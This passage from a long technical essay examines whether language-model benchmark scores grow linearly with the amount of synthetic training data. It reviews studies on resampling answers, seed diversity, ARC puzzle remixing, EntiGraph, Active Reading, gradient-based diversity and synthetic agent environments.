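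Learning from one exposure is the least realistic condition. Yang and colleagues cite findings that language models need to see a fact in hundreds or even thousands of different forms before they learn it. Suppose each of the 10,000 items takes 100 exposures. If a developer finishes one item before starting the next, the score still rises in a straight line, by one percentage point per 10,000 examples. If the developer instead goes through the whole list 100 times, writing one new example per item on each pass, the score stays at 0% for the first 990,000 examples and then rises to 100% during the last pass. Drawing items at random gives a steep S-curve, with scores of about 16% at 900,000 examples and 84% at 1.1 million.

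Real models do not have such a sharp threshold, and the rise would be smoother if items needed different numbers of exposures. Still, the example shows that an even spread over topics can postpone gains instead of keeping them steady, and that the curve for random generation can bend upwards, which cannot happen in the one-exposure model.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) discusses artificial data built in layers, where rules expand each symbol into a string of lower-level symbols. A learner can infer a rule only when it has enough examples to tell a real correlation from chance. For a classification task in which all rules are equally common, that takes about v·m^L examples, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of rules for each symbol, and L the number of layers. With 10 symbols, 5 rules each and 3 layers,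 the threshold is about 1,250 examples, and a fourth layer raises it to 6,250. The learning curve is an S-curve centred near the threshold, and experiments with deep neural networks for image recognition confirmed the shape. If reasoning skills resemble such rules, varied examples of a skill could add little until there are enough of them, and adding new skills too early would leave too few examples of each.

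### Flattening without any repeats

The coverage model counts an example as new if its item is new. Sorscher and colleagues analysed a setting where every example is different but the curve still flattens, so the coverage model can't explain the flattening. Their learner is a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" perceptron learns the teacher's boundary from them. The student's error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled points.

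A one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose the boundary is an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and each example is a number labeled as above or below it. After 1,000 random numbers, the nearest ones on either side of the threshold are typically about a thousandth apart. Most of the later numbers fell outside the interval that could still contain the threshold, so the student learned nothing from them. Choosing the midpoint of that interval each time achieves the same precision with 10 examples, because each label halves the interval.

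Sorscher and colleagues had to select points from a random pool, so they kept those that a rough preliminary student placed nearest to the boundary. When they kept a fixed share of the pool, the error fell exponentially at first, then went back to falling as 1/n. To sustain the exponential decline, the share has to shrink as the pool grows. With a shrinking share, each kept example supplied a roughly constant amount of information, whereas random examples supply less and less. When the pool was small, keeping the hardest points was worse than keeping random ones, and keeping the easiest worked best because the student had not yet learned the basics.

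The ranking also has to be accurate. If the preliminary student's boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, then in theory keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Beyond that limit, the error returns to a power law. A similar effect appeared with photographs of house numbers, where the error was bounded below by a power law when the network doing the ranking had trained for only 4 passes, but not when it had trained for 40.

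This is the strongest theoretical case for deliberate selection, but even here the score does not grow linearly. An exponential fall in error would be an extremely good result for a developer, but accuracy would still level off as it neared its maximum, so its curve would be nearly straight only at the start.

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, offer a theory whose title suggests a direct answer to the question of redundancy. They analyse kernel regression, a method that predicts a value for a new input from the values of similar training inputs. The relevant property of the data is its spectrum, which lists how much the inputs vary in each independent direction, from the largest amount to the smallest. If the i-th amount falls as i^(−β), the avoidable error falls as n^(−α), with

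α = 2s/(2s + 1/β).

Here s measures how much the quantity to be predicted depends on the main directions of variation. With s = 0.5, the exponent α is 0.55 for β = 1.2, 0.67 for β = 2 and 0.83 for β = 5, and it always stays below 1. A steeper spectrum (larger β) therefore speeds up learning, but the curve remains a power law and never becomes linear or exponential.

Bi and Calhoun call 1/β the redundancy of the data, but it is almost the opposite of redundancy in the sense of repeated content. A generator that fills in a few templates produces inputs that vary in only a few directions. The spectrum of these data is steep, so their redundancy in Bi and Calhoun's sense is low, and a model quickly learns to predict more data of the same kind. The formula assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not account for the benefit of covering topics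 that a narrow generator leaves out, which is the main reason to want diversity.

The derivation also contains a slip. It assumes that the spectrum falls as i^(−1/β), but the proof requires i^(−β), and a larger β means a steeper spectrum only in the second form. The formula holds with that correction. Bi and Calhoun checked it on simulated data, where the measured slope was close to the predicted 0.67 for s = 0.5 and β = 2. They list the lack of tests on real datasets as a limitation.

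## What happens when more data is made from the same source?

The coverage model predicts diminishing gains from drawing repeatedly on one source. Most published curves cannot be used to test this, because developers tend to enlarge the source along with the dataset. For example, Microsoft's SynthLLM turns web documents into questions, and an obvious way to get more questions is to add documents. If scores then rise, the cause could be either the extra questions or the extra documents.

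Guo and colleagues designed their study to separate these effects. In fixed-source generation, the developer makes more examples from the same seeds and generator. In source expansion, the developer adds new seeds, or brings in another generator or a stronger one. The comparison used about two billion generated tokens and more than 500 training runs.

### From one answer per question to 32

Guo and colleagues used 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of graduate-level subjects, as seeds. For each question, a generator wrote worked answers until it had 32 correct ones, checked against the answer key by a separate model. They then fine-tuned models on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 correct answers per question, so the largest datasets held roughly 60,000 examples. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the weaker Qwen2.5-72B as generators, and trained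 two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the answers from each. They ran each combination three times and tested the models on other SuperGPQA questions in the same subject.

The table gives average accuracy for two of the four pairings.

| Answers per question | Llama trained on DeepSeek's answers: mathematics | The same: physics | Qwen2-7B trained on Qwen2.5-72B's answers: mathematics | The same: physics |
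|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3% | 25.1% | 30.7% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 31.8% | 26.0% | 31.2% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 32.4% | 26.5% | 32.2% | 24.3% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 25.6% |
| 32 | 38.6% | 32.7% | 33.8% | 26.2% |

Llama's mathematics score rose at every step, but each extra answer per question added less. The average gain per extra answer was about 1 point between one and four answers, 0.36 points between four and 16, and 0.12 points between 16 and 32, so growth was far from linear. But the gain per doubling stayed fairly steady, at about 1.6, 2.2 and 1.9 points over the same ranges. Growth was therefore close to log-linear, with no sign of levelling off yet.

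Scores rose more slowly with answers from the weaker generator, Qwen2.5-72B, and one model trained on them, Llama, stopped improving after 16 answers per question. Llama scored 34.1% in mathematics with 16 answers per question and 34.0% with 32. In physics, it scored 26.9% and 26.7%.

### How good is the evidence for a ceiling?

Guo and colleagues describe all these curves with the formula P_max − A·r^(−α), a power-law approach to the ceiling P_max, where r is the number of answers per question. To test the formula, they fitted it to the results for up to 16 answers and forecast the score at 32. Across the eight combinations of generator, trained model and subject, the forecasts were off by 0.45 points on average and by 0.76 at worst.

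That is accurate, but it is weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists. A log-linear forecast, which has no ceiling, missed by 0.54 points on average, and using the score at 16 answers as the forecast missed by 0.85. Scores at 32 answers had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.9 points between repeated runs, so an advantage of 0.09 points is too small to distinguish the power law from the logarithm. The two formulas can also give nearly the same curve, because r^(−α) is close to 1 − α·ln r when α is small, and the fitting procedure allowed α to go as low as 0.02. The log-linear forecast overshot mainly for pairings that had already begun to flatten.

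The choice of generator mattered. At 32 answers per question, Qwen2-7B scored 8.6 points higher in mathematics and 4.0 higher in physics when trained on DeepSeek's data than when trained on Qwen2.5-72B's. For Llama, the gaps were 4.6 and 6.0 points. All four gaps were 1.1 to 2.0 points wider than at 16 answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that a stronger generator raises the ceiling, but a steeper slope would also widen the gaps, and DeepSeek's curves have not flattened enough to show where they would level off. The ceiling is also not simply the generator's own score, since Qwen2.5-72B gets 46.6% on the mathematics questions, more than 12 points above either model trained on its data.

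A generator that scores highly itself does not necessarily produce the best training data. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) argues this from experiments that fine-tuned small Qwen models on nine generators' answers to the same questions. A developer can also add generators instead of replacing one. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), a small model was trained on a fixed number of solutions drawn from one to five generators, followed by the same reinforcement learning in each case. On OMEGA, a test that requires combining mathematical skills in new ways, every mixture of generators beat the single one.

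### A new question or another answer?

A developer can produce a fixed number of examples by writing a few answers to each of many questions or many answers to each of a few. Guo and colleagues compared datasets of the same size built from all of their seed questions, a random half of them, or a random quarter. For example, about 14,700 mathematics examples could be eight answers to each of 1,833 questions, 16 answers to each of half of them, or 32 answers to each of about 458.

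In physics, using all the questions gave the best score at each of the four totals tested. In mathematics, using all the questions and using a quarter of them worked about equally well when the total was small, but the full set did better at larger totals. The coverage model predicts this pattern, since a small set of questions should run out of new content sooner.

The result held on a much larger and more mixed collection of science and mathematics questions, with DeepSeek as the generator and Qwen3-4B as the trained model. Training on one answer to each of 320,000 questions gave a higher score than training on two answers to each of 160,000 or four answers to each of 80,000. When the number of questions stayed at 80,000 or 160,000, extra answers barely raised the score.

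In both experiments, however, the extra questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so each new seed was an example of the type of question the benchmark contains. Such seeds are about the most useful a developer could add, and questions from other sources might improve scores less.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found no such advantage for additional questions. They generated about 64,000 candidate solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, kept the correct ones, and varied how many problems the solutions covered. On average across five mathematics benchmarks, models trained on 500 problems with 128 attempts each did about as well as models trained on 16,000 problems with four attempts each. This held for all four models they trained. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) likewise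 reports that five solutions to each of 10 problems worked about as well as one solution to each of 50.

The number of questions cannot explain the disagreement, because the smallest set in Guo and colleagues' mathematics experiment, about 458, was close to 500. The difference probably comes from what the models still had to learn. Yu and colleagues argue that training on long solutions mainly teaches working habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation. In support, they found that models trained only on solutions with wrong final answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones. A few hundred problems are enough to demonstrate such habits, but graduate-level physics also requires knowledge of particular topics, and a question about magnetism will not teach much about optics however many solutions are generated for it.

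### Questions written from old questions

A developer who runs out of real questions can ask a model to write more. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek write new questions from the existing ones, then filtered out those that were malformed or too similar. This left about four times as many new questions as original ones.

With the same number of answers per question, the invented questions gave better scores than the original seeds, but their dataset was four times as large. When Guo and colleagues matched the totals by giving each original seed four times as many answers, the original seeds gave better scores. The apparent benefit of the new questions had come from the additional examples.

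Their instructions to DeepSeek may have contributed to this. The model had to write a question in the same subfield and of similar difficulty, and if the original concerned a particular family of theorems, the new one had to stay within it. These rules excluded paraphrases, but also most of the variety that could have added coverage. The model also wrote the answer key for each invented question. If the key is wrong, the correctness check will keep wrong answers and discard right ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that invented questions might still help with a larger budget or on other tasks.

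### Varying the answers

If repeated answers to one question resemble each other too much, making them more varied ought to help. Guo and colleagues tried eight changes to the way they generated or chose answers, and none brought a reliable improvement over plain resampling:

- choosing the answers whose embeddings lay furthest apart;
- giving the generator a random persona before each answer;
- lowering the temperature, the setting for how much chance goes into each choice of word, from 1.2 to 0.6 or 0.001;
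- skipping the correctness check, in two versions;
- having a model correct wrong answers, with or without showing the original mistake.

In mathematics, the average effects ranged from a loss of 0.99 points to a gain of 0.35.

The changes did alter the data. In physics, personas raised the average difference in wording between answers to one question from 0.48 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means two answers share no words, but the best score fell by 0.84 points. Skipping the correctness check raised the share of wrong answers from 3.3% to 43.2%, and the best score rose by 0.31 points. Part of that gain may have come from hard questions that the check would have removed, because with the set of questions unchanged, 15.4% of answers were wrong and the score fell by 0.51 points.

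One of these results fits poorly with the coverage explanation. At a temperature of 0.001, a model picks its most probable next word almost every time, so its answers to one question should be nearly identical. Llama scored 29.3% in mathematics and 25.1% in physics when trained on one ordinary DeepSeek answer per question, and 38.6% and 32.7% when trained on 32. When trained on DeepSeek's low-temperature answers, it scored 36.3% and 31.7%. That is about three-quarters of the improvement from 32 ordinary answers in mathematics, and seven-eighths in physics.

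Additional training is a more likely cause of that part of the gain than new content, which can hardly account for it. Every model made eight passes over its dataset, so training on 32 answers per question took about 32 times as many steps as training on one. Kopiczko and colleagues likewise found that many passes over a few solutions can work better than one pass over many. DeepSeek's most probable answers may also be easier to learn from than the ones it produces at a high temperature. Training on one answer per question for 256 passes, which takes as many steps as eight passes over 32 answers, would show how much the other 31 contribute. The comparisons between sets of questions avoid this problem because they hold the number of examples constant.

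### Remixing a hundred puzzles

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of visual puzzles, seems to reverse the finding about seeds. It uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on which most AI systems did poorly at the time. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

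The researchers wrote 100 seeds by hand, each for one puzzle from ARC's training set. A seed contains an English description of the rule, a Python function that applies it, and another function that produces random starting grids. In one seed, the starting grid has two patterns of maroon cells separated by a blue bar, and the solution colours teal every position that is empty in both patterns.

To make a new puzzle, a language model reads a sample of the descriptions and writes a new description that recombines or alters their ideas. The pipeline then finds the seeds whose descriptions are most similar to the new one and shows them to a language model, which writes code for the new rule. Running the code produces the grids. Automatic checks remove puzzles whose code fails, gives inconsistent results or leaves every grid unchanged.

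Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these puzzles. One copy writes a program that should reproduce the examples, and the other outputs the answer grid directly. The combined system uses a program if it finds one that fits the examples, and otherwise uses the direct answer.

In their main scaling experiment, Li and colleagues kept the 100 seeds fixed and increased the number of synthetic puzzles from 20,000 to 100,000. Accuracy on 400 validation puzzles improved but stayed between roughly 5% and 15%. With 100,000 puzzles, the program-writing model solved 11.1% and the direct model 13.5%. They also compared 25, 50 and 100 seeds, using 40,000 synthetic puzzles each time, and found that adding seeds soon stopped helping. They reason that each seed introduces a few core concepts, so a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones.

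The growth with more puzzles could be linear or log-linear, and a small benefit from more seeds could have gone unnoticed. The range from 20,000 to 100,000 is little more than two doublings, and at 12% accuracy on 400 puzzles, the standard error from the choice of puzzles is about 1.6 points.

A better generator had a much larger effect. The combined system's score rose from 19.5% to 26.5% when GPT-4 replaced the smaller GPT-4o-mini in writing the descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini still wrote the code. Most of the improvement came from the program-writing model, which rose from 11.1% to 18.8%, while the direct model rose from 13.5% to 15.3%. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to richer and more diverse puzzles.

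They then built two larger datasets. For ARC-Heavy, they wrote 60 more seeds, based on training puzzles that their models still found difficult, and produced 200,000 synthetic puzzles from the resulting 160 seeds. ARC-Potpourri has 400,000 puzzles, a quarter of which came from ReARC, another researcher's set of hand-written programs that covers every ARC training puzzle. Without extra training at test time, the direct model scored 19.3% after training on ARC-Heavy and 29.1% after training on ARC-Potpourri. Because ARC-Potpourri is both twice as large and drawn from more varied sources, this comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from adding more puzzles from the same source and how much came from adding new sources.

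### Why do the two studies disagree about seeds?

The ARC experiment did not test the kind of repetition that Guo and colleagues studied, in which the same physics question gets another answer. A remixed ARC puzzle has a new rule, which can combine ideas from several seeds. Even 25 seeds give 2,300 different groups of three, and 100 seeds give 161,700. The ARC equivalent of another answer would be to run a seed's own code again, which gives new grids for the same rule. Li and colleagues did not compare that with remixing.

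The invented physics and mathematics questions resemble remixed puzzles more closely, but they did worse than plain resampling, probably in part because of how they were made. DeepSeek started from one question and had to stay close to it, whereas the ARC generator could draw on several puzzles at once. Running the code also guarantees that the output grids follow the programmed rule, while an invented exam question can come with a wrong answer.

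An ARC seed is also more relevant to the rest of its benchmark than a graduate-level physics question is. ARC's puzzles draw on recurring ideas such as symmetry, counting and objects that block each other, and one seed can demonstrate several of them. Li and colleagues also wrote a library of routines for tasks that came up in many seeds, such as drawing shapes and detecting symmetry, and gave it to the generator. If the runs with 25 seeds used the full library, they still benefited from work on the other 75. Graduate-level physics has many more separate topics, so each question covers a smaller part of the benchmark.

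The range of budgets does not readily explain the disagreement. Guo and colleagues found that extra questions mattered more as the total grew, but they stopped at 32 examples per seed, while the ARC experiment used between 400 and 1,600. If remixes stopped helping as quickly as repeated answers do, 25 seeds should have done much worse than 100. Still, 40,000 puzzles may have been too few to exhaust even 25 seeds, and more seeds might have helped at 400,000. Comparing 25 seeds with 100 at several dataset sizes, as Guo and colleagues did with their questions, would test this.

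The two studies agree more about ceilings than about seeds. In both, a stronger generator raised scores without more examples, so the source limits what a given amount of data can achieve. Neither study found the point at which more data from a strong generator stops helping. Llama stopped improving with more answers from Qwen2.5-72B, but both models trained on DeepSeek's answers were still improving at 32 answers per question. In the ARC experiment, adding seeds stopped helping, but adding puzzles continued to help up to 100,000.

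## Does deliberate diversity bring gains closer to linear?

Guo and colleagues varied the answers to a fixed set of questions and saw no reliable benefit. Developers can vary the data much more widely by telling the generator which facts to write about, asking it to treat the same text in different ways, or rejecting new problems that resemble old ones. If redundancy causes the diminishing returns, these methods should keep gains linear for longer. Beating random generation would not be enough to show this, though, because a log-linear curve can become steeper, or last for more doublings of the data before it levels off, while each additional batch of the same size still adds less than the one before.

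### Many texts about a few books

*Synthetic continued pretraining* uses EntiGraph, which varies the content of the synthetic text by naming the entities that GPT-4 should discuss. The test, QuALITY, has 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 books and articles, and the model has to answer them without access to the texts. Accuracy rose log-linearly up to 455 million synthetic tokens, ending at 56.2%.

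For comparison, Yang and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the whole texts with three fixed prompts, for easy, medium and hard versions. Diversity made accuracy rise faster than this rewriting did, up to the 38 million tokens at which they stopped generating rewrites. It is unclear whether diversity also made accuracy keep rising for longer, because they stopped before the gains from rewriting levelled off.

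Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, compared methods over a longer range. In Active Reading, a model first lists ways to study a document, such as putting its events on a timeline or explaining a concept by analogy. It then applies each one separately, producing many different texts about the same facts. The researchers generated about 4 billion words with each method and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. They tested it on SimpleWikiQA, 3,449 obscure factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

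Training repeatedly on the original articles gave 15.9%, training on paraphrases 25.7%, and training on question-answer pairs 47.9%. Active Reading gave 63.3%, or 66.3% when the prompt also described the upcoming test. Gains from paraphrases flattened early. Question-answer pairs did well in small amounts, but their gains flattened later, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. Diversity did make the gains last longer here, but Lin and colleagues did not fit a formula to the curve, so it could be log-linear or have one of several other shapes.

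When the researchers added variety by including synthetic text covering four or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They restored it by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, and by mixing in a much larger amount of ordinary pretraining text.

### Covering an answer without teaching it

One of these results is hard to explain with the coverage model. Lin and colleagues took 100 of the test questions and had a larger Llama model judge whether each synthetic passage contained the answer. The question-answer data covered the most answers, although the model learned much less from it than from Active Reading. The differences in coverage were small, and with every method most questions were answerable after 75 passages, early in the curve. If one exposure were enough to learn a fact, scores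 should have stopped rising at about that point.

Lin and colleagues think variety of form explains the difference. Active Reading's texts about a given document shared fewer word sequences with one another than the question-answer pairs or paraphrases did. This fits the finding that a model needs to see a fact in many forms before it can use that fact.

Another possible cause is that the question-answer pairs had only short answers. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a brief explanation to each answer. When an 8-billion-parameter model generated the data, models learned more per token from these pairs than from any of three kinds of synthetic document, including Active Reading. Without the explanations, accuracy was poor. Some of the shortfall in the earlier experiment may therefore be due to the missing explanations rather than a lack of variety.

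### Mixing two kinds of lesson

Han and colleagues tested plain rewriting, EntiGraph, Active Reading and question-answer pairs with explanations on QuALITY, using up to 700 million synthetic tokens. Performance levelled off with all four. The best reached about 62%, while the same model scored 65.3% without the extra training when it looked up relevant passages. Performance still levelled off when a 70-billion-parameter generator replaced the 8-billion-parameter one. At 88 million tokens, the larger generator improved the document methods by 4.5% on average and the question-answer pairs by only 0.1%.

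The researchers then trained on equal amounts of question-answer pairs and Active Reading documents, both from the larger generator. Accuracy rose log-linearly to 67.0% at 700 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

Greater variety alone does not explain this, because a mixture of the three kinds of document barely beat Active Reading documents alone. Han and colleagues argue that documents mainly supply facts, while question-answer pairs also teach the model how to recall a fact and reason from it to an answer. They compared the gradients of different examples on a scale where 1 means identical. The gradients of question-answer pairs about fiction and those about medical records had a similarity of at least 0.94, whereas the gradients of pairs and documents about the same texts had a similarity of at most 0.26.

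They also combined documents about the QuALITY texts with question-answer pairs about medical records. Accuracy on QuALITY rose faster than with the documents alone, which supports the idea that some of what a model learns from question-answer pairs carries over between subjects. However, their graph counts only the tokens about QuALITY, so it leaves out the additional training on the medical pairs. Pairs about the QuALITY texts themselves worked best.

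Another change did make the documents more diverse, in both wording and meaning, at every dataset size. Han and colleagues gave the generator a question about the source text and told it to focus on that question while rewriting. When mixed with question-answer pairs, the new documents made the log-linear curve steeper and raised accuracy to 68.2%. The advantage appeared only beyond about 175 million tokens, more than 100 times the length of the original texts. We would expect this if redundancy limits the gains, since repeated content becomes a serious problem only once there is a lot of synthetic text. But documents built around questions also resemble the test more closely, which could account for some of the gain.

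### Why did the original curves keep rising?

EntiGraph and Active Reading were both still improving at the end of their original studies but levelled off in Han and colleagues' comparison. That comparison's set-up differed from those of the original studies in several ways.

| | Original EntiGraph study | Original Active Reading study | Later comparison on QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | 265 books and articles | about 6,000 Wikipedia articles | the same 265 books and articles |
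| Generator | GPT-4 | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 8 or 70 billion parameters |
| Trained model | Llama 3 8B, base version | Llama 3.1 8B, base version | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned to follow instructions |
| Most synthetic text | 455 million tokens | 4 billion words | 700 million tokens |
| Average per source text | 1.7 million tokens | about 0.7 million words | 2.6 million tokens |

Differences in the amount of synthetic text per source probably explain much of the disagreement about Active Reading. The original study's four billion words covered many more documents than the later study's 700 million tokens. A word is typically a little more than one token, so each Wikipedia article received less than half as much synthetic text as each QuALITY text. The original curve may have stopped before the point where the later one flattened. The studies also used different tests and different comparison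 data, as the question-answer pairs in the original study had no explanations.

For EntiGraph, the difference in length is smaller. Levelling off by 700 million tokens doesn't contradict a rise up to 455 million, and Yang and colleagues expected a plateau after the log-linear stage. Their model may also have had more left to learn, since it finished at 56.2%, below both the 64.5% ceiling in their fitted formula and the 62% at which the best older recipe levelled off.

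The generator is another likely cause. GPT-4 may have generated more distinct content from each pair of entities than the Llama models did, which would delay repetition. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Yang and colleagues have published their synthetic corpus, so training the later study's model on it would show whether the generator or the trained model matters more.

### Diversity that the model can feel

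That heading's idea comes down to measurement: two problems count as different if training on them would change the model differently. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, turned this into a score called G-Vendi. For each example, they compute the gradient in a small model with half a billion parameters, compress it to 1,024 numbers and scale it to length 1. They then compare every pair of examples. If g_i is the gradient of example i and n is the number of examples, the comparisons form a table K with entries

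K_ij = g_i · g_j / n.

The eigenvalues of this table, λ_1, λ_2 and so on, add up to 1 and show how much of the dataset lies along each independent direction. The score is

G-Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i).

The score is the effective number of directions in which a dataset's examples push the model. A dataset scores 1 if all its examples push the same way, and 50 if they divide equally among 50 directions at right angles to each other. If they split 90–10 between two such directions, the score is only about 1.4, because few examples push in the second direction.

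Jung and colleagues tested the measure on 300 training sets of different sizes and diversity, drawn from large pools of synthetic problems in mathematics and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. For mathematics sets of 100,000 examples, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance on seven benchmarks that differed from the seed problems. Using text embeddings instead of gradients in the same formula gave a correlation of 0.75. A varied set of 10,000 problems often beat a less varied set of 100,000. Size mattered more on the test sets of the two collections that supplied the seed problems.

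Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the G-Vendi diversity score, so added diversity had diminishing returns. Even if a generator increased this score in proportion to the number of examples, performance would still grow roughly logarithmically with the number of examples.

The type of diversity mattered as well. Jung and colleagues compared a collection generated from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas (short descriptions of people, used as themes for generation) with one generated from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. They measured performance as a percentage of what the same model achieved after training on the full pool. As the collections grew from 10,000 to 50,000 examples, performance rose from 54.8% to 63.5% with many seeds and from 38.2% to 42.1% with many personas. Varied seeds gave a higher starting score and about twice the gain, though results with many personas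 fluctuated by 7 or 8 points between runs. The persona collection nevertheless scored higher on an embedding-based measure of diversity. Because the number of seeds also differed a hundredfold, the comparison supports expanding the source material at least as much as it supports clever prompting.

In a separate experiment on dataset size, personas beat both ordinary generation and the researchers' own method below about 5,000 examples. The persona curve then flattened and ended at the same level as ordinary generation, so the early results alone would have favoured the wrong method. Personas and ordinary generation both saturated at around 50,000 to 100,000 examples.

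That method, Prismatic Synthesis, groups the existing problems by their gradients and generates new ones from a few examples in the pool. It keeps only those that fall into sparsely filled groups, then repeats the process. Performance continued to improve beyond 100,000 examples. At the largest size, PrismMath-7B, a model trained on a million problems, averaged 75.3% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.1% before this training. Jung and colleagues stopped the other two methods at 100,000, so there is no randomly generated set of a million to compare it with. The number of examples also leaves out rejected problems. If sparse groups become harder to fill, each useful example could take more work to produce even while performance keeps improving as examples are added.

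*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* describes a similar pattern on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge. Accuracy stopped improving sooner when examples varied only within a topic than when they also varied across topics. Difficulty affected the slope too, since adding easy examples barely improved accuracy on that test.

### Variety during pretraining

Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, so there is more opportunity for a single style to stop helping. Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested this in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. Their dataset, BeyondWeb, contains good web pages rewritten in many formats and styles. They compared its lead over ordinary web text on 14 benchmarks with the leads of datasets that rely on one style, such as textbook-like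 writing or questions and answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, BeyondWeb's lead was still growing after 180 billion training tokens, while the leads of the single-style datasets had levelled off.

A dataset's lead over web text can grow even if its own score doesn't grow linearly, because the web-text score is flattening. Maini and colleagues give enough figures to place three points on BeyondWeb's own curve. The model reached about 56.6% after 23.2 billion tokens, 61.1% after 66.2 billion and 63.7% after 180 billion. It gained about 0.10 percentage points per billion tokens over the first interval and about 0.02 over the second. The gain per doubling of tokens also fell, from 3.0 percentage points to 1.8, so the most varied dataset in the comparison flattened faster than a log-linear curve would.

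Repetition also complicates the contrast with single-style data, since it may account for some of the levelling off instead of the uniform style. Cosmopedia, the textbook-like dataset, has only about 27 billion tokens. Because synthetic text made up 40% of the training mixture, training the 8-billion-parameter model took nearly three passes through Cosmopedia, and training a smaller model on a trillion tokens took about 15.

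Varied prompts do not guarantee better data either. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rewritten web pages with synthetic textbooks. To encourage diversity, the textbooks were generated from random keywords and for different audiences. Models trained only on these textbooks predicted text notably worse than models trained on ordinary web pages. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary ones. But when budgets were large, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss as ordinary pages alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training data.

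Kang and colleagues also compared the vocabulary of each dataset with that of their test texts. Ordinary web pages had the widest vocabulary and the closest match but did not give the best results, so neither variety of words nor similarity to the test explains why the mixture worked. The loss curves followed a power law with a floor. Fits to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. This is good evidence that the loss curve flattens over this range, but it doesn't show how benchmark scores change.

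### When variety and volume have to grow together

The experiments so far mostly change diversity by changing the generation method. In *PLUREL*, Kothapalli, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) instead measured diversity by the number of artificial databases in the training data. They wrote a program that creates databases of linked tables, such as customers, products and purchases, and trained a model to fill in hidden cells. They varied the number of databases from 8 to 1,024 and the amount of training data from 0.5 billion to 32 billion tokens, with a separate run for each of the 56 combinations.

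Adding only tokens or only databases helped up to a point. With few databases, more tokens eventually raised the loss on unseen synthetic databases, because the model was fitting peculiarities of the ones it had. The loss also eventually rose when databases were added without enough tokens, because the model saw too little of each. The best loss for each number of databases followed a power law, as did the best loss for each number of tokens. Kothapalli and colleagues fitted these power laws without the largest settings, which were twice the scale of those in the fits, and the formulas predicted the held-out results reasonably well.

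Models trained on only 8 to 32 synthetic databases performed worse on real databases as the number of training tokens increased. With more synthetic databases, additional tokens helped, but the improvement levelled off. Diversity therefore increased the amount of data that was useful, but did not remove the limit set by the difference between synthetic and real data.

The program chose each database's structure at random from a wide range of settings and did not check what it had already produced, so it counts as random generation under the definitions used here. A broad generator can evidently provide useful variety for a long time without deliberate steering, which makes it hard to divide methods simply into random and diverse.

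### Steeper and longer, but not straight

In none of these experiments did a benchmark score grow linearly with the amount of synthetic data over a wide range. The clearest effect of diversity is a steeper log-linear curve, as with EntiGraph and with Han and colleagues' question-focused documents. Diversity can also delay levelling off, as with Active Reading and probably Prismatic Synthesis. *SemanticAgent* (2026) generates examples for turning questions into database queries. Its more varied data likewise did best throughout, but every method had diminishing returns.

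The EntiGraph results come closest to linear growth. Yang and colleagues' fitted formula gives 51.1% at 38 million tokens, 53.8% at 228 million and 56.1% at 455 million. At 228 million tokens, a straight line between the first and last points would give 53.4%, and a logarithmic curve would give 54.7%. The formula is closer to the straight line, but the two alternatives differ by only 1.3 points, and the sampling of questions alone gives each measured score a standard error of about 0.7 points.

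Even if this stretch is truly linear, the gains are slow. It adds about 1.2 points per 100 million tokens, whereas the first 38 million tokens supplied about 70% of the total gain. In the coverage model, the curve is nearly straight here because the generator has used up the common links between entities and is slowly working through the rare ones.

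## What do synthetic tasks and environments for agents show?

In the database experiments, increasing only the number of databases or only the number of training tokens helped up to a point. Training data for agents has even more parts to vary. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search function or a file editor. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning in synthetic environments.

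Suppose an environment imitates an airline's booking system, with a database of flights and passengers, tools for searching and changing bookings, and rules about refunds. One task might be to move a passenger to an earlier flight. The agent attempts the task several times. After each attempt, a program checks whether the final state of the database is correct, and training rewards the successes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model can either predict the result of each action itself or write a program that computes the results. The main studies of scaling use programs.

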